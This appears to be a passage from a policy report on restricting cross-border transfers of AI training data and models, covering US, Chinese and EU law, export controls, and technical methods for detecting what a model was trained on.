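The rules cover any amount of location data from listed government sites, and any amount of personal data marketed as belonging to government staff. They still apply if the seller removes names. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of answers to common questions, explains that even anonymised records can identify people once someone has enough of them.

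The civil penalty can reach $377,700 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) described enforcement as active in August 2026 but cited no penalty the department had imposed.

Private plaintiffs have been quicker to act, although the rule gives them no right to sue. They rely on a federal wiretapping law that normally allows an interception if one party consents, unless its purpose was to commit a crime or other legal wrong. They argue that sending data to a country of concern is such a wrong. In June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let one of these cases, *Baker v. Index Exchange*, proceed.

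A separate 2024 statute, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, bars data brokers from selling identifiable sensitive data about Americans to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to entities they control. It has no volume threshold and covers more kinds of data, including photos and private messages. But it applies only to brokers selling data they did not collect from the people it describes. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act and sent warning letters to 13 brokers in February 2026, according to Orrick's *FTC warns data brokers of possible violations of foreign adversary data protection* (2026).

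### Two sales to a Chinese laboratory

Suppose an American company removes the names from 50,000 transcripts of conversations between doctors and 20,000 American patients, then sells the transcripts to a Beijing AI laboratory for $2 million. The laboratory is a covered person because it is based in China. The sale is data brokerage, the transcripts reveal people's medical conditions, and 20,000 patients is twice the threshold for health data. The sale is therefore prohibited, and the civil penalty could reach $4 million.

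The same company also sells the laboratory a simulated office, with a copy of a chat app, invented staff and 500 coding tasks, for $800,000. This sale is legal under the program because the Department of Justice's rule, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, excludes data that "does not relate to an individual", even if it is a trade secret. The 2024 statute does not apply either, because the simulated employees are not real people.

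The simulated office may well improve the laboratory's models more. The rule restricts data according to its sensitivity, which has little to do with how much a model can learn from it. The thresholds are also based on the number of people, not tokens. If 9,000 patients each had 100 conversations of 2,000 tokens, the dataset would hold 1.8 billion tokens and still fall below the health threshold. Three unrelated vendors could each sell the laboratory a dataset of that size without reaching the threshold, because the rule adds up sales only between the same seller and the same buyer. Deliberately splitting one sale among them would be illegal evasion.

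The laboratory also has lawful substitutes for the transcripts. It can pay American doctors to write conversations with imaginary patients, so the text relates to no real individual. It can also offer Americans a health chatbot and keep what they type, since collecting data directly from the people it concerns is not data brokerage.

### Extending the program to AI development services

Dagher proposes closing the gap that allows the second sale. The president would issue a new executive order declaring the supply of AI development services to countries of concern a national emergency. The Department of Justice would then write a rule covering products such as expert reasoning and training environments.

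Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to find out who owned the customer and what it planned to train, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs. Publicly available datasets and environments would stay exempt.

At twice the value of the deal, the maximum civil penalty for the $800,000 office would be $1.6 million. The whistleblower reward that Dagher counts on would be 10 to 30 percent of that, or $160,000 to $480,000, which is enough to tempt a contractor. But the scheme, which draws on a $300 million fund, pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, and the civil penalty for a single sale below $500,000 could not reach that amount. Contractors would have little financial reason to report small sales unless the government combined several in one case.

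Blocking some workarounds would require specific clauses. Under the present rule, an American subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as a US person, so it can usually buy data unless the government designates it or the purchase is meant to evade the rule. A list of developers would have to include such subsidiaries. A Chinese laboratory could also use the public-data exemption by paying a vendor to build an environment and then publish it. The rule could prevent this by treating commissioned work as a service even if the vendor later releases it.

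Intermediaries are harder to deal with. The current rule requires American sellers of personal data to prohibit foreign buyers from reselling it to countries of concern, and to report any violation within 14 days of learning of it. A similar clause would cover honest resellers of training environments, but not foreign vendors, or contractors who change employers.

### The Berman Amendment

The legal obstacle to Dagher's plan is the Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the program. The amendment stops presidents from using the act to regulate trade in "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of the amendment, since the app carried users' videos across borders.

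The Department of Justice reads the amendment narrowly. Its rule protects only expressive material, not data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". The material must also be finished by the time the parties make the deal, so a dataset built to a customer's specification is not protected.

In comments on the draft rule, some companies and groups objected that ordinary data is information too. They also cited *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' general deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Department of Justice replied that Congress had expressly given the executive branch the power to define the act's terms, and that the department's reading was the best one anyway. It compared the rule to privacy laws on the sale of customer records, which courts have upheld against free-speech challenges.

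That comparison works for patient records but less well for the products Dagher wants to restrict, some of which are prose written by experts. The table shows how the department's definition applies to those products.

| Product | Expressive? | Finished before the deal? | Would a ban probably survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom office simulation with automatic grading | Mostly functional | No | Yes |
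| Legal memos written to a laboratory's order | Yes | No | Probably |
| The same memos, later sold from a catalogue | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Ready-made coding environment | Mostly functional | Yes | Probably, if courts accept the department's definition |

Dagher avoids part of the problem by targeting data made as a service. A vendor could respond by writing its legal memos in advance and selling the same collection to every customer, which would look much like selling a textbook. The proposal's legal case is therefore strongest for custom environments. Congress could avoid the Berman Amendment by passing a new statute, although the First Amendment would still apply.

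### China's rules on sending data abroad

China's Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data by the harm its exposure could cause. Important data could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Core data, a stricter category, concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, major aspects of people's welfare or major public interests. Unlike the US program, the law can therefore cover data that doesn't describe individuals, such as maps and industrial measurements.

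A company that wants to send important data out of China must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company describes the data, the recipient and the purpose, and the regulator judges the risk. Large transfers of personal information also need an assessment, but a separate law governs them.

The system was slow and vague, partly because companies could not tell which data counted as important. In March 2024 the regulator relaxed it in several ways.

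- Companies need not submit data for assessment as important data unless the authorities have told them it is important or published a notice to that effect.
- Most companies need no special procedure to send ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year. Between 100,000 and one million, they can use a standard contract or certification. Above that, or for sensitive information about 10,000 people or more, they need an assessment.
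- Foreign data that a company processes in China can leave again if the company has added no Chinese personal information or important data. A Chinese firm can therefore label a foreign customer's images and send them back.
- Free-trade zones can list the data that still needs a procedure and let the rest go.

The assessments stop some transfers. By March 2025 the regulator had ruled on 44 applications involving important data and rejected seven. It allowed 325 of the 509 data items in those applications (about 64 percent) to leave the country.

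These rules weren't written for simulated offices, which companies would normally be free to export from China too, but that may change. Dagher cites a report that China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data. The ministry also runs China's technology export catalogue, which would suit such a restriction better than privacy law.

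### The EU's rules and the TikTok decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows personal data to leave the EU only on certain grounds. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough. Such decisions cover Japan and American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, but not China. Companies sending data to China usually rely on standard contract clauses, and must check that Chinese law does not make those clauses ineffective. Exceptions such as a person's explicit consent are too narrow for routine bulk transfers.

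In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, including €485 million for unlawful transfers to China. The case was mainly about staff in China who could view European users' data on servers elsewhere. Remote access counted as a transfer, and TikTok had not shown that the data received protection equivalent to the EU's. TikTok had also told the regulator that it stored no European data in China, then disclosed in April 2025 that it had found some there. The commission gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers. TikTok appealed, and an Irish court let the transfers continue during the appeal.

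An AI developer could break the same rule by giving its engineers in Beijing access to European users' conversations on a server in Dublin. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek's app from their German stores because the app unlawfully sent users' data to China.

Regulators disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data. If it does, sending its parameters to China may also count as a transfer. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because its parameters hold only fragments of language and relations between them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a more cautious position in December 2024. It will treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or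 by accident, is insignificant.

The US rule takes a similar approach in one of its examples. An American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and licenses it to its parent. The licence is illegal because the chatbot can reproduce patients' records and the subsidiary should know that it can. Under either approach, a developer that prevents a model from memorising records may well be able to send the model abroad, along with most of what it learned.

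Reforms that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would make training inside the EU easier. They would confirm that developers can rely on a "legitimate interest" to train on personal data, subject to safeguards. They would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that a coded dataset might not count as personal for a company with no realistic way to identify the people in it. The narrower definition could also make some coded datasets easier to send abroad, but the EU's data protection authorities oppose it.

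### Whether these laws limit capability or move training

The table compares the two earlier products under the three systems. In each case the patients live in the country the data is leaving.

| Transfer | 20,000 patients' conversations, names removed | Simulated office with invented staff |
|---|---|---|
| United States to China | Prohibited | Allowed |
| China to United States | Security assessment if patients remain identifiable, or if the data is important | Usually allowed |
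| EU to China | Needs a GDPR transfer ground if patients remain identifiable | GDPR does not apply |

These laws have little effect on general pretraining because they mostly do not restrict public text. The US program exempts data that is lawfully available in widely distributed media. The EU Court of Justice held in 2003 that putting personal data on a web page is not in itself a transfer abroad.

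For private records, the laws often have more effect on where a developer trains than on what its models can do. A Chinese company's American subsidiary can buy patient transcripts, train on them in the United States with local staff, and send its parent a model that does not reveal them. This costs more than copying the transcripts to Beijing and requires chips and engineers in the United States, but the company may end up with much the same model.

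A Chinese developer can also train on Chinese patients' records, so withholding American records does more to protect information about Americans than to keep medical skill out of Chinese models. Replacing the American records may still take time. Dagher quotes a Z.ai co-founder who complained that China's high-quality data is "fragmented and scattered".

Transfer laws restrict capability more when a developer cannot train where the data is. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla send driving video abroad, while the US government would not let it train its driving software in China. Tesla instead trained in simulation with the help of public internet videos of Chinese roads, and it released new driver-assistance features in China the following month. Musk said China's bus lanes, whose hours of use vary, were particularly difficult, so this training may not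 have matched what Tesla could have done with its own cars' footage.

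## Putting training data under export control

Data transfer laws mainly protect records about people. Export controls cover technical know-how, so they may be a better tool for restricting data that improves models. US export rules have so far barely applied to training data. Unusually, a Chinese draft of October 2026 restricts some models because of the data they were trained on.

### How US rules classify information

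The Export Administration Regulations cover software and technology as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists controlled items and gives each an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 3E001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

Most technology entries cover only information "required" for a listed item. Here, "required" refers only to the part that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance that put the item on the list. A guide to cleaning factory floors doesn't qualify, even if an advanced chip plant uses it.

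The regulations do not cover published information. Information counts as published once anyone can get it, for instance from a public website or a library, and pass it on without restriction. Information that people must pay for still counts if anyone may subscribe.

An exporter can classify a dataset by asking four questions.

1. Is it published? If so, no licence is needed.
2. If not, is it technology or software in the regulations' sense?
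3. Is any of it required for a listed item?
4. Who will receive it, and in which country?

An ordinary web corpus such as FineWeb falls outside export control because anyone can download it. A company may keep its private crawl's page selection and quality scores secret, but the pages themselves are public, and the scores don't help anyone build an item on the control list.

Suppose a Texas chipmaker wants a partner in Shanghai to train a model on 40,000 records of machine settings and defects from its most advanced production line. The records are unpublished information for producing chips. Settings that make the advanced features possible are probably required technology, so sending them to China would need a licence. Records of routine steps also used on older production lines may not be required technology. The company would have to separate the two or treat the whole dataset as controlled.

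| Dataset | Published? | Required for a listed item? | Licence for an ordinary Chinese company? | Licence for Zhipu? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Yes | Irrelevant | No | No |
| Scientific journals open to any subscriber | Yes | Irrelevant | No | No |
| Private simulated office | No | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Settings for making advanced chips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column differs because Zhipu is on the Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to send it even unlisted software. A simulated office is largely software, so a vendor that sold one to Zhipu without a licence would probably already be breaking the law. It's less clear whether the law covers a file of legal memos, which isn't software and may not count as technology for developing a model. Adding buyers to the Entity List could restrict some training environments without any new rule about data, although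 buyers might still get them through middlemen or affiliates that aren't on the list.

Export control also applies inside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the employee is a permanent resident or has protected status such as asylum. If BIS listed a broad class of training data, American AI companies might need licences to share it with their own researchers from China. This would seriously burden companies that recruit worldwide, which is a good reason to keep any listing narrow.

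### The short-lived control on model weights

In January 2025 BIS added an entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Framework. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computation than the largest open-weight model. BIS argued that the wider controls were necessary for national security and foreign policy.

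Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it, so the model-weight control had almost no practical effect.

The entry covered model weights but not the datasets or methods used to produce them. A developer could therefore have needed a licence to send a model to Beijing but not to send its training data. The distinction makes some sense, because the weights contain the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a company that receives only the data must still pay for the computation.

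An earlier rule came closer to controlling training data. In January 2020, BIS temporarily required a licence for certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. The rule applied only to software that let a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, for the network to learn from. It covered this tool for producing labelled data, but not the images themselves.

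Since 2025, US policy has mostly focused on chips again. AI Central, a newsletter, describes a partial relaxation of the controls in December 2025 and a March 2026 bill in Congress to build tracking technology into chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a second policy, under which the Commerce Department promotes sales of complete American AI systems abroad. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres also concerns computing power.

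By contrast, Smart AI Trends (2026) reports that a US order extended export control to model weights and to services that run models for customers in June 2026. But Smart AI Trends is an anonymous blog, which is weak evidence for such a large change, and the order it describes does not cover datasets.

### Free speech and published information

BIS could try to narrow the exclusion for published information, as it has done before. Some computer files for making guns stay under control even when someone posts them online, if a 3D printer or machine tool can use them directly. A government lawyer might compare a training dataset to such a file, because a training program also processes it automatically. The comparison would be weak for a web corpus, which consists largely of people's writing.

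The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

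Private transfers to foreign companies are easier to restrict than public posting. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a case about American know-how for making rocket and missile parts, a federal appeals court accepted controls on technical data but read the law as covering only data significantly and directly related to listed weapons. A licence requirement for selling unreleased chip-production records to a named customer would fit that reasoning fairly well, but a ban on posting a general text corpus would not.

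Export controls would face the same Berman Amendment limits as emergency powers, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the current regulations, carries over the amendment's protection for informational materials. So, as under the Data Security Program, a US control would be legally safest if it covered only unpublished, functional datasets made to order.

### China's draft of October 2026

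On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), a proposal to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. China has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. Under the version in force since July 2025, which CSET translated as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporters need a licence for a restricted one.

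| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on core data | Export prohibited |
| Large models trained on important data | Licence |
| Large models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten | Licence |
| Advanced agents, such as systems that coordinate 60 or more agents at once | Licence, or prohibited if mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure |
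| Design of advanced AI chips, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators | Licence |

The first two entries depend on where a model's training data came from, and core data is the stricter category. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary outlet linked to Chinese state television, explains that these entries apply regardless of the model's size. One sensitive dataset could therefore make a small model impossible to export, while a much larger model trained on public text would need only a licence.

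Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on public text, then fine-tunes one copy on port records that the authorities have designated as important data. The original model is far below the size thresholds, so the developer can usually send it abroad freely. The developer needs a licence to export the fine-tuned copy, and could not export it at all if the port records were core data.

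This test is stricter than the American and European approaches to personal data in trained models, which depend on whether someone could extract the records. The Chinese entries depend only on what went into training, which is simpler to state and covers general skills learned from sensitive data as well as memorised facts. They may also cover a model that learned almost nothing from the data, since the published wording sets no minimum amount.

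The wording also leaves unclear whether the restriction covers distilled models. If a developer trains a student model on answers from a model that learned from core data, a regulator could argue that the student was also trained on core data, but the developer could plausibly reply that it was never trained on the original records. The final catalogue should settle this, because otherwise a developer could avoid the restriction by training one more model.

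Meeting any one of the size thresholds is enough. Llama 3 70B took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train (estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens), or 6 percent of the computation threshold. Nanfengchuang, a magazine based in Guangzhou, names Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters. It puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion, below the parameter threshold, but counts it among the world's top ten. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) cautions that the ministry itself has not said which models the list would cover.

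### What companies could still send abroad

The draft does not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, but a developer would need a licence to release a new open-weight model that the list restricts. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that such releases would qualify for automatic licensing. The ministry says this would let companies export almost as soon as they file.

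Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through an API, a website or an app, according to the ministry's answers in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would normally need a licence. A company that ran the model on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence.

That answer covers only restricted models, so it doesn't settle whether a company could offer foreigners API access to a model trained on core data. The parameters would stay in China, but customers could distil what the model had learned into their own models. The exemption for restricted models has the same weakness.

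One rule already in force, since 16 October, requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. They must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. Deals already under way must be registered too. Registration is not a licence, and exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

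The rule on changes of ownership probably reflects the Manus case. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. With registration, officials would learn of such a sale earlier. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes a trade lawyer who expects the registration requirement to affect cross-border investments and company sales as well as ordinary technology deals.

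The registration duty has not stopped open releases so far. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek had registered too, and that both companies had gone ahead. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and companies must keep registering until the final catalogue takes effect.

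### Why the draft names models instead of datasets

Three months before the draft, Chinese officials were discussing options that included restricting transfers abroad of data used to train the most advanced models, according to a *Financial Times* report of 21 July cited in Brandsit's *China may restrict exports of AI technology and chips*. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the options for the models themselves ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

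Token Runner, Nanfengchuang and Global Times describe no entries that name a dataset or a method of producing one. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions restricted information-processing technologies, including voice recognition. Such an entry could conceivably cover a tool for preparing speech data, but it would not restrict the training data itself.

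China may have seen no need for a new entry for data, because important data already needs a security assessment before it leaves the country. A Beijing free-trade zone's 2024 list of controlled data has a section on AI training data, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun. The new entries would close a different gap, in which a company keeps sensitive data in China but exports a model trained on it.

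This would still leave out much of the data that improves models, such as expert-written coding tasks and simulated offices. If China's data vendors catch up with American ones, Beijing might reconsider the July idea of restricting training data directly.

### Whether either country could enforce a data control

Unlike physical goods, files usually do not pass through customs. At four bytes per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 13 hours. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes less than half an hour over the same connection. A thousand expert solutions may fit in an email attachment.

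Both countries therefore rely on exporters to classify their own technology and apply for licences. The risk of punishment encourages them to comply, and US criminal penalties are as severe as those under the Data Security Program. When an American vendor sells to a foreign customer, there are contracts, payments and witnesses for investigators to look for. Such evidence is harder to find when a company moves a dataset between its own offices.

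Rules based on a model's training data are even harder to enforce, because an official usually can't tell from a finished model what it was trained on. China can enforce them more easily against companies on its own territory, because its authorities can demand their records. But a developer that buys a mixed dataset may not know that part of it is sensitive, and a foreign buyer has little chance of finding out.

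The data entries could still change developers' behaviour even if there are few prosecutions. A developer that hopes to sell abroad has a reason to keep important data out of its main model and use it only in separate versions for Chinese customers. The entries would then limit the information about certain Chinese industries in exported models, with little effect on the models' general ability. Few commercial developers are likely to have core data, so the outright ban probably matters most for specialised models built for the state or for critical infrastructure.

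Open-weight release is the hardest case, because it cannot be undone. A licence can prevent a release only if officials examine the model first. Automatic licensing leaves little time for that, though Beijing still learns what companies plan to publish and could later end automatic licensing for the strongest models. The top-ten test is also hard to apply to new models, because it relies on public evaluations at the time of export, and a model may have no ranking until outsiders have tried it. If a company first offered the model through an API, the model would have a ranking before the company released its weights.

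In the summer of 2026, Gradient Flow advised businesses to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would be available for download, and to have a backup. That advice still seems sensible, even though the October draft is much more lenient on open releases than some of the options officials had discussed.

### What each government is trying to protect

US officials say their controls are meant to keep advanced AI from rivals, and they focus on chips because China still depends on foreign ones. US rules often treat countries differently. China's commerce ministry describes its draft as routine and not aimed at any country. It argues that uncontrolled spread of AI could help attackers write malicious software and threaten critical infrastructure. That reason fits the draft's entries on hacking tools but does little to explain the entry for every model above 2 trillion parameters.

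Chinese commentators give another reason. The trade scholar Cui Fan told Global Times that the catalogue can stop foreigners from cherry-picking China's best technology. The Manus case fits this explanation better than the one about malicious software. The draft is also less neutral between countries than the ministry suggests, because it promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.

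AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the exemption for APIs could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitors transfers of the technology itself. China wants foreign customers for its models, and it has good reason to leave most of them open. The United States also wants to sell AI abroad, but its developers already refuse Chinese customers, and its strongest control is on hardware. Neither government has made a general control on training data central to its policy. Such a control would burden American AI companies and raise constitutional problems in the United States, and China can already use another law to stop its most sensitive data from leaving the country.

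## Checking what a model was trained on

A restriction deters developers only if someone can detect violations. Some checks need only the finished model, but others need the developer's records, and getting those usually takes a law, a court or the developer's cooperation.

### Whether a model finds a text familiar

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training on a text makes its tokens more probable to the model, so the simplest test looks for a low average loss on the text. A variant, Min-K%, averages only the least probable tokens, because any decent model predicts the easy ones even in text it hasn't seen. Researchers grade these tests by AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

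Many early successes came from an unfair comparison between older and newer texts. Researchers used Wikipedia articles written before a model's training as the training texts and newer articles as the outside texts, and Min-K% reached an AUC of about 0.7. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with training and held-back articles from the same period, and the AUC fell to nearly 0.5. When it compared the held-back articles with newer ones, the AUC returned to 0.7 even though the model had trained on neither group, so the test had been detecting the articles' age. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found strong differences of this kind in all six datasets it examined.

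Fair tests of whether a text was in a model's training data give weak results, even with great effort. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to learn what score to expect when each text was or wasn't in the training data. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods on open models, and the best averaged 0.68. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that such tests give weak results because a model usually reads each text once among a vast number of others, and because texts outside the training data share much of their wording with texts inside it.

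In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training on a document once. They reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and added one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin flip. The reference was the institute's own run, which included none of these documents. The statistic was the difference between the two models' average log-probabilities for a document.

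When a document new to the model was inserted once into the training data, it gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unused documents, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the used ones. A refined statistic raised this to 8.8 percent. If one in 500 screened documents had been in the training data, more than 99 percent of those flagged by the simpler test would be false alarms. Outsiders would also lack such a good reference model.

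Repetition makes training data much easier to detect. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6 percent after one copy to 79 percent after eight, though the second figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Post-training hid little of the evidence, since 89 percent of the average effect remained afterward.

### Adding up weak signals

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when it used a weaker reference, the model saved just before that stage of training.

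An outsider with no reference model needs thousands of documents to check whether a model was trained on them. In the same experiment, average log-probability alone had an AUC of 0.519. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, training documents score about 0.067 standard deviations higher than unused ones. With n documents in each group, the gap between the two averages is 0.067 × √(n/2) standard errors.

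| Documents in each group | Gap in standard errors | Chance of detecting use, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 2,700 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 99.9% |

Averaging also magnifies every other difference between the groups. Suppose the developer never used the archive, but the comparison articles are slightly harder to predict, which produces an AUC of 0.519. With 10,000 articles in each group, the test would wrongly indicate that the developer used the archive 99.9 percent of the time. Real differences can be much larger. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused scientific papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

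To check whether a model was trained on their texts, an owner needs comparison texts that are similar but that the developer never had, such as unpublished drafts. Maini and colleagues combined many membership tests, which estimate whether a text was in the training data, into one score. They then used a t-test to compare the average scores of the suspect and comparison texts. With about 1,000 passages per dataset, they correctly identified training data from every part of a large public corpus at p < 0.1 (a false-alarm risk below 10 percent), with no false alarms on held-back text.

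That worked because the corpus's makers had split it at random. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) tried the method on one blogger's posts, also split at random, and got a false positive for posts the model had never seen. The differences in subject between posts were enough to cause the error. They propose having a model write the comparison texts, then correcting for the difference between human and machine writing.

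Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object that even perfectly matched drafts are an unfair comparison, because other websites quote and discuss a published article but not its unpublished draft. A model can therefore assign higher probability to the article than to the draft without having been trained on it. They conclude that nobody can put a reliable limit on the false-alarm rate for a commercial model whose training data is secret. Dataset inference is better suited to deciding whom to investigate than to proving a case. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services hide.

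### Memorised passages

Extraction gives stronger evidence. The tester prompts the model with the start of a passage and measures how likely it is to continue word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. They multiplied the probabilities of the 50 target tokens to get the probability of reproducing the whole target. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 percent probability would reproduce the target only 0.5 percent of the time, so they counted anything above 0.1 percent as memorised.

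Researchers tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some famous titles. Passages that it would reproduce at least 1 percent of the time covered 91 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel. To check for false alarms, the researchers also tested the model on a novel published after its training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a probability of being reproduced below 10^-13 percent.

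Commercial chatbots can also reproduce long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced passages of up to 9,070 words from the same *Harry Potter* novel nearly word for word, while GPT-4.1 reproduced passages of up to 821 words.

A model may have been trained on a text even if a test fails to extract it. Llama's training data also included *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, but the same test recovered only 0.4 percent of the book. Even when extraction succeeds, it doesn't show where the developer got the text, which matters if the developer is accused of ignoring one site's crawler block.

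### Planted strings and watermarks

An owner can prepare evidence before training by adding a random string, called a canary, to their text. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. After training, the owner ranks all one billion possible numbers by the model's loss, lowest first. If the model never saw the article or anything derived from it, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Zhang and colleagues prove that its chance of landing in the top k is at most k divided by the number of candidates. The real number would therefore land in the top 1,000 by luck only once in a million times.

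The test's false-alarm rate is known exactly, but the test may miss most breaches. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues had to repeat 100-token strings 1,000 times to reach an AUC of 0.75 on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Deduplication would remove many such copies. Hausenloy and colleagues propose marking hazardous documents, but a developer who wants the documents can delete a recognisable marker and keep the rest.

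Newer methods spread the mark through the text. With *STAMP Your Content* (2025), an owner rewords each document several times with different secret keys, publishes one version and keeps the others. A paired t-test then checks whether the published versions are more predictable to the model. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) uses invisible marks and ranks them against unpublished ones. Ordinary text cleaning might strip out the invisible marks.

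AI companies can watermark their models' answers in a similar way. In a common scheme, a secret key marks some of the possible next tokens as "green", and the model slightly favours them. A student model trained on the answers picks up the same bias, so a company can detect distillation by testing the student itself, as well as by looking at account traffic.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) bounds the p-value by exp(−2n(g − γ)²), where n is the number of predictions, g the observed share of green tokens and γ the expected share. If half of all tokens are green and a suspected student chooses green 51 percent of the time, the bound after 10,000 predictions is 0.14, which is too high to prove anything. After 50,000 predictions it is 0.00005.

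In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected training on watermarked answers with p < 10^-5 when these made up 5 percent of the fine-tuning text. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a far stronger result, a p-value of 3.7 × 10^-110, for a student model trained entirely on watermarked reasoning. Watermarking did not noticeably reduce that student's gain in mathematics. In both experiments, the testers could read the student's predictions directly, as with an open-weight model.

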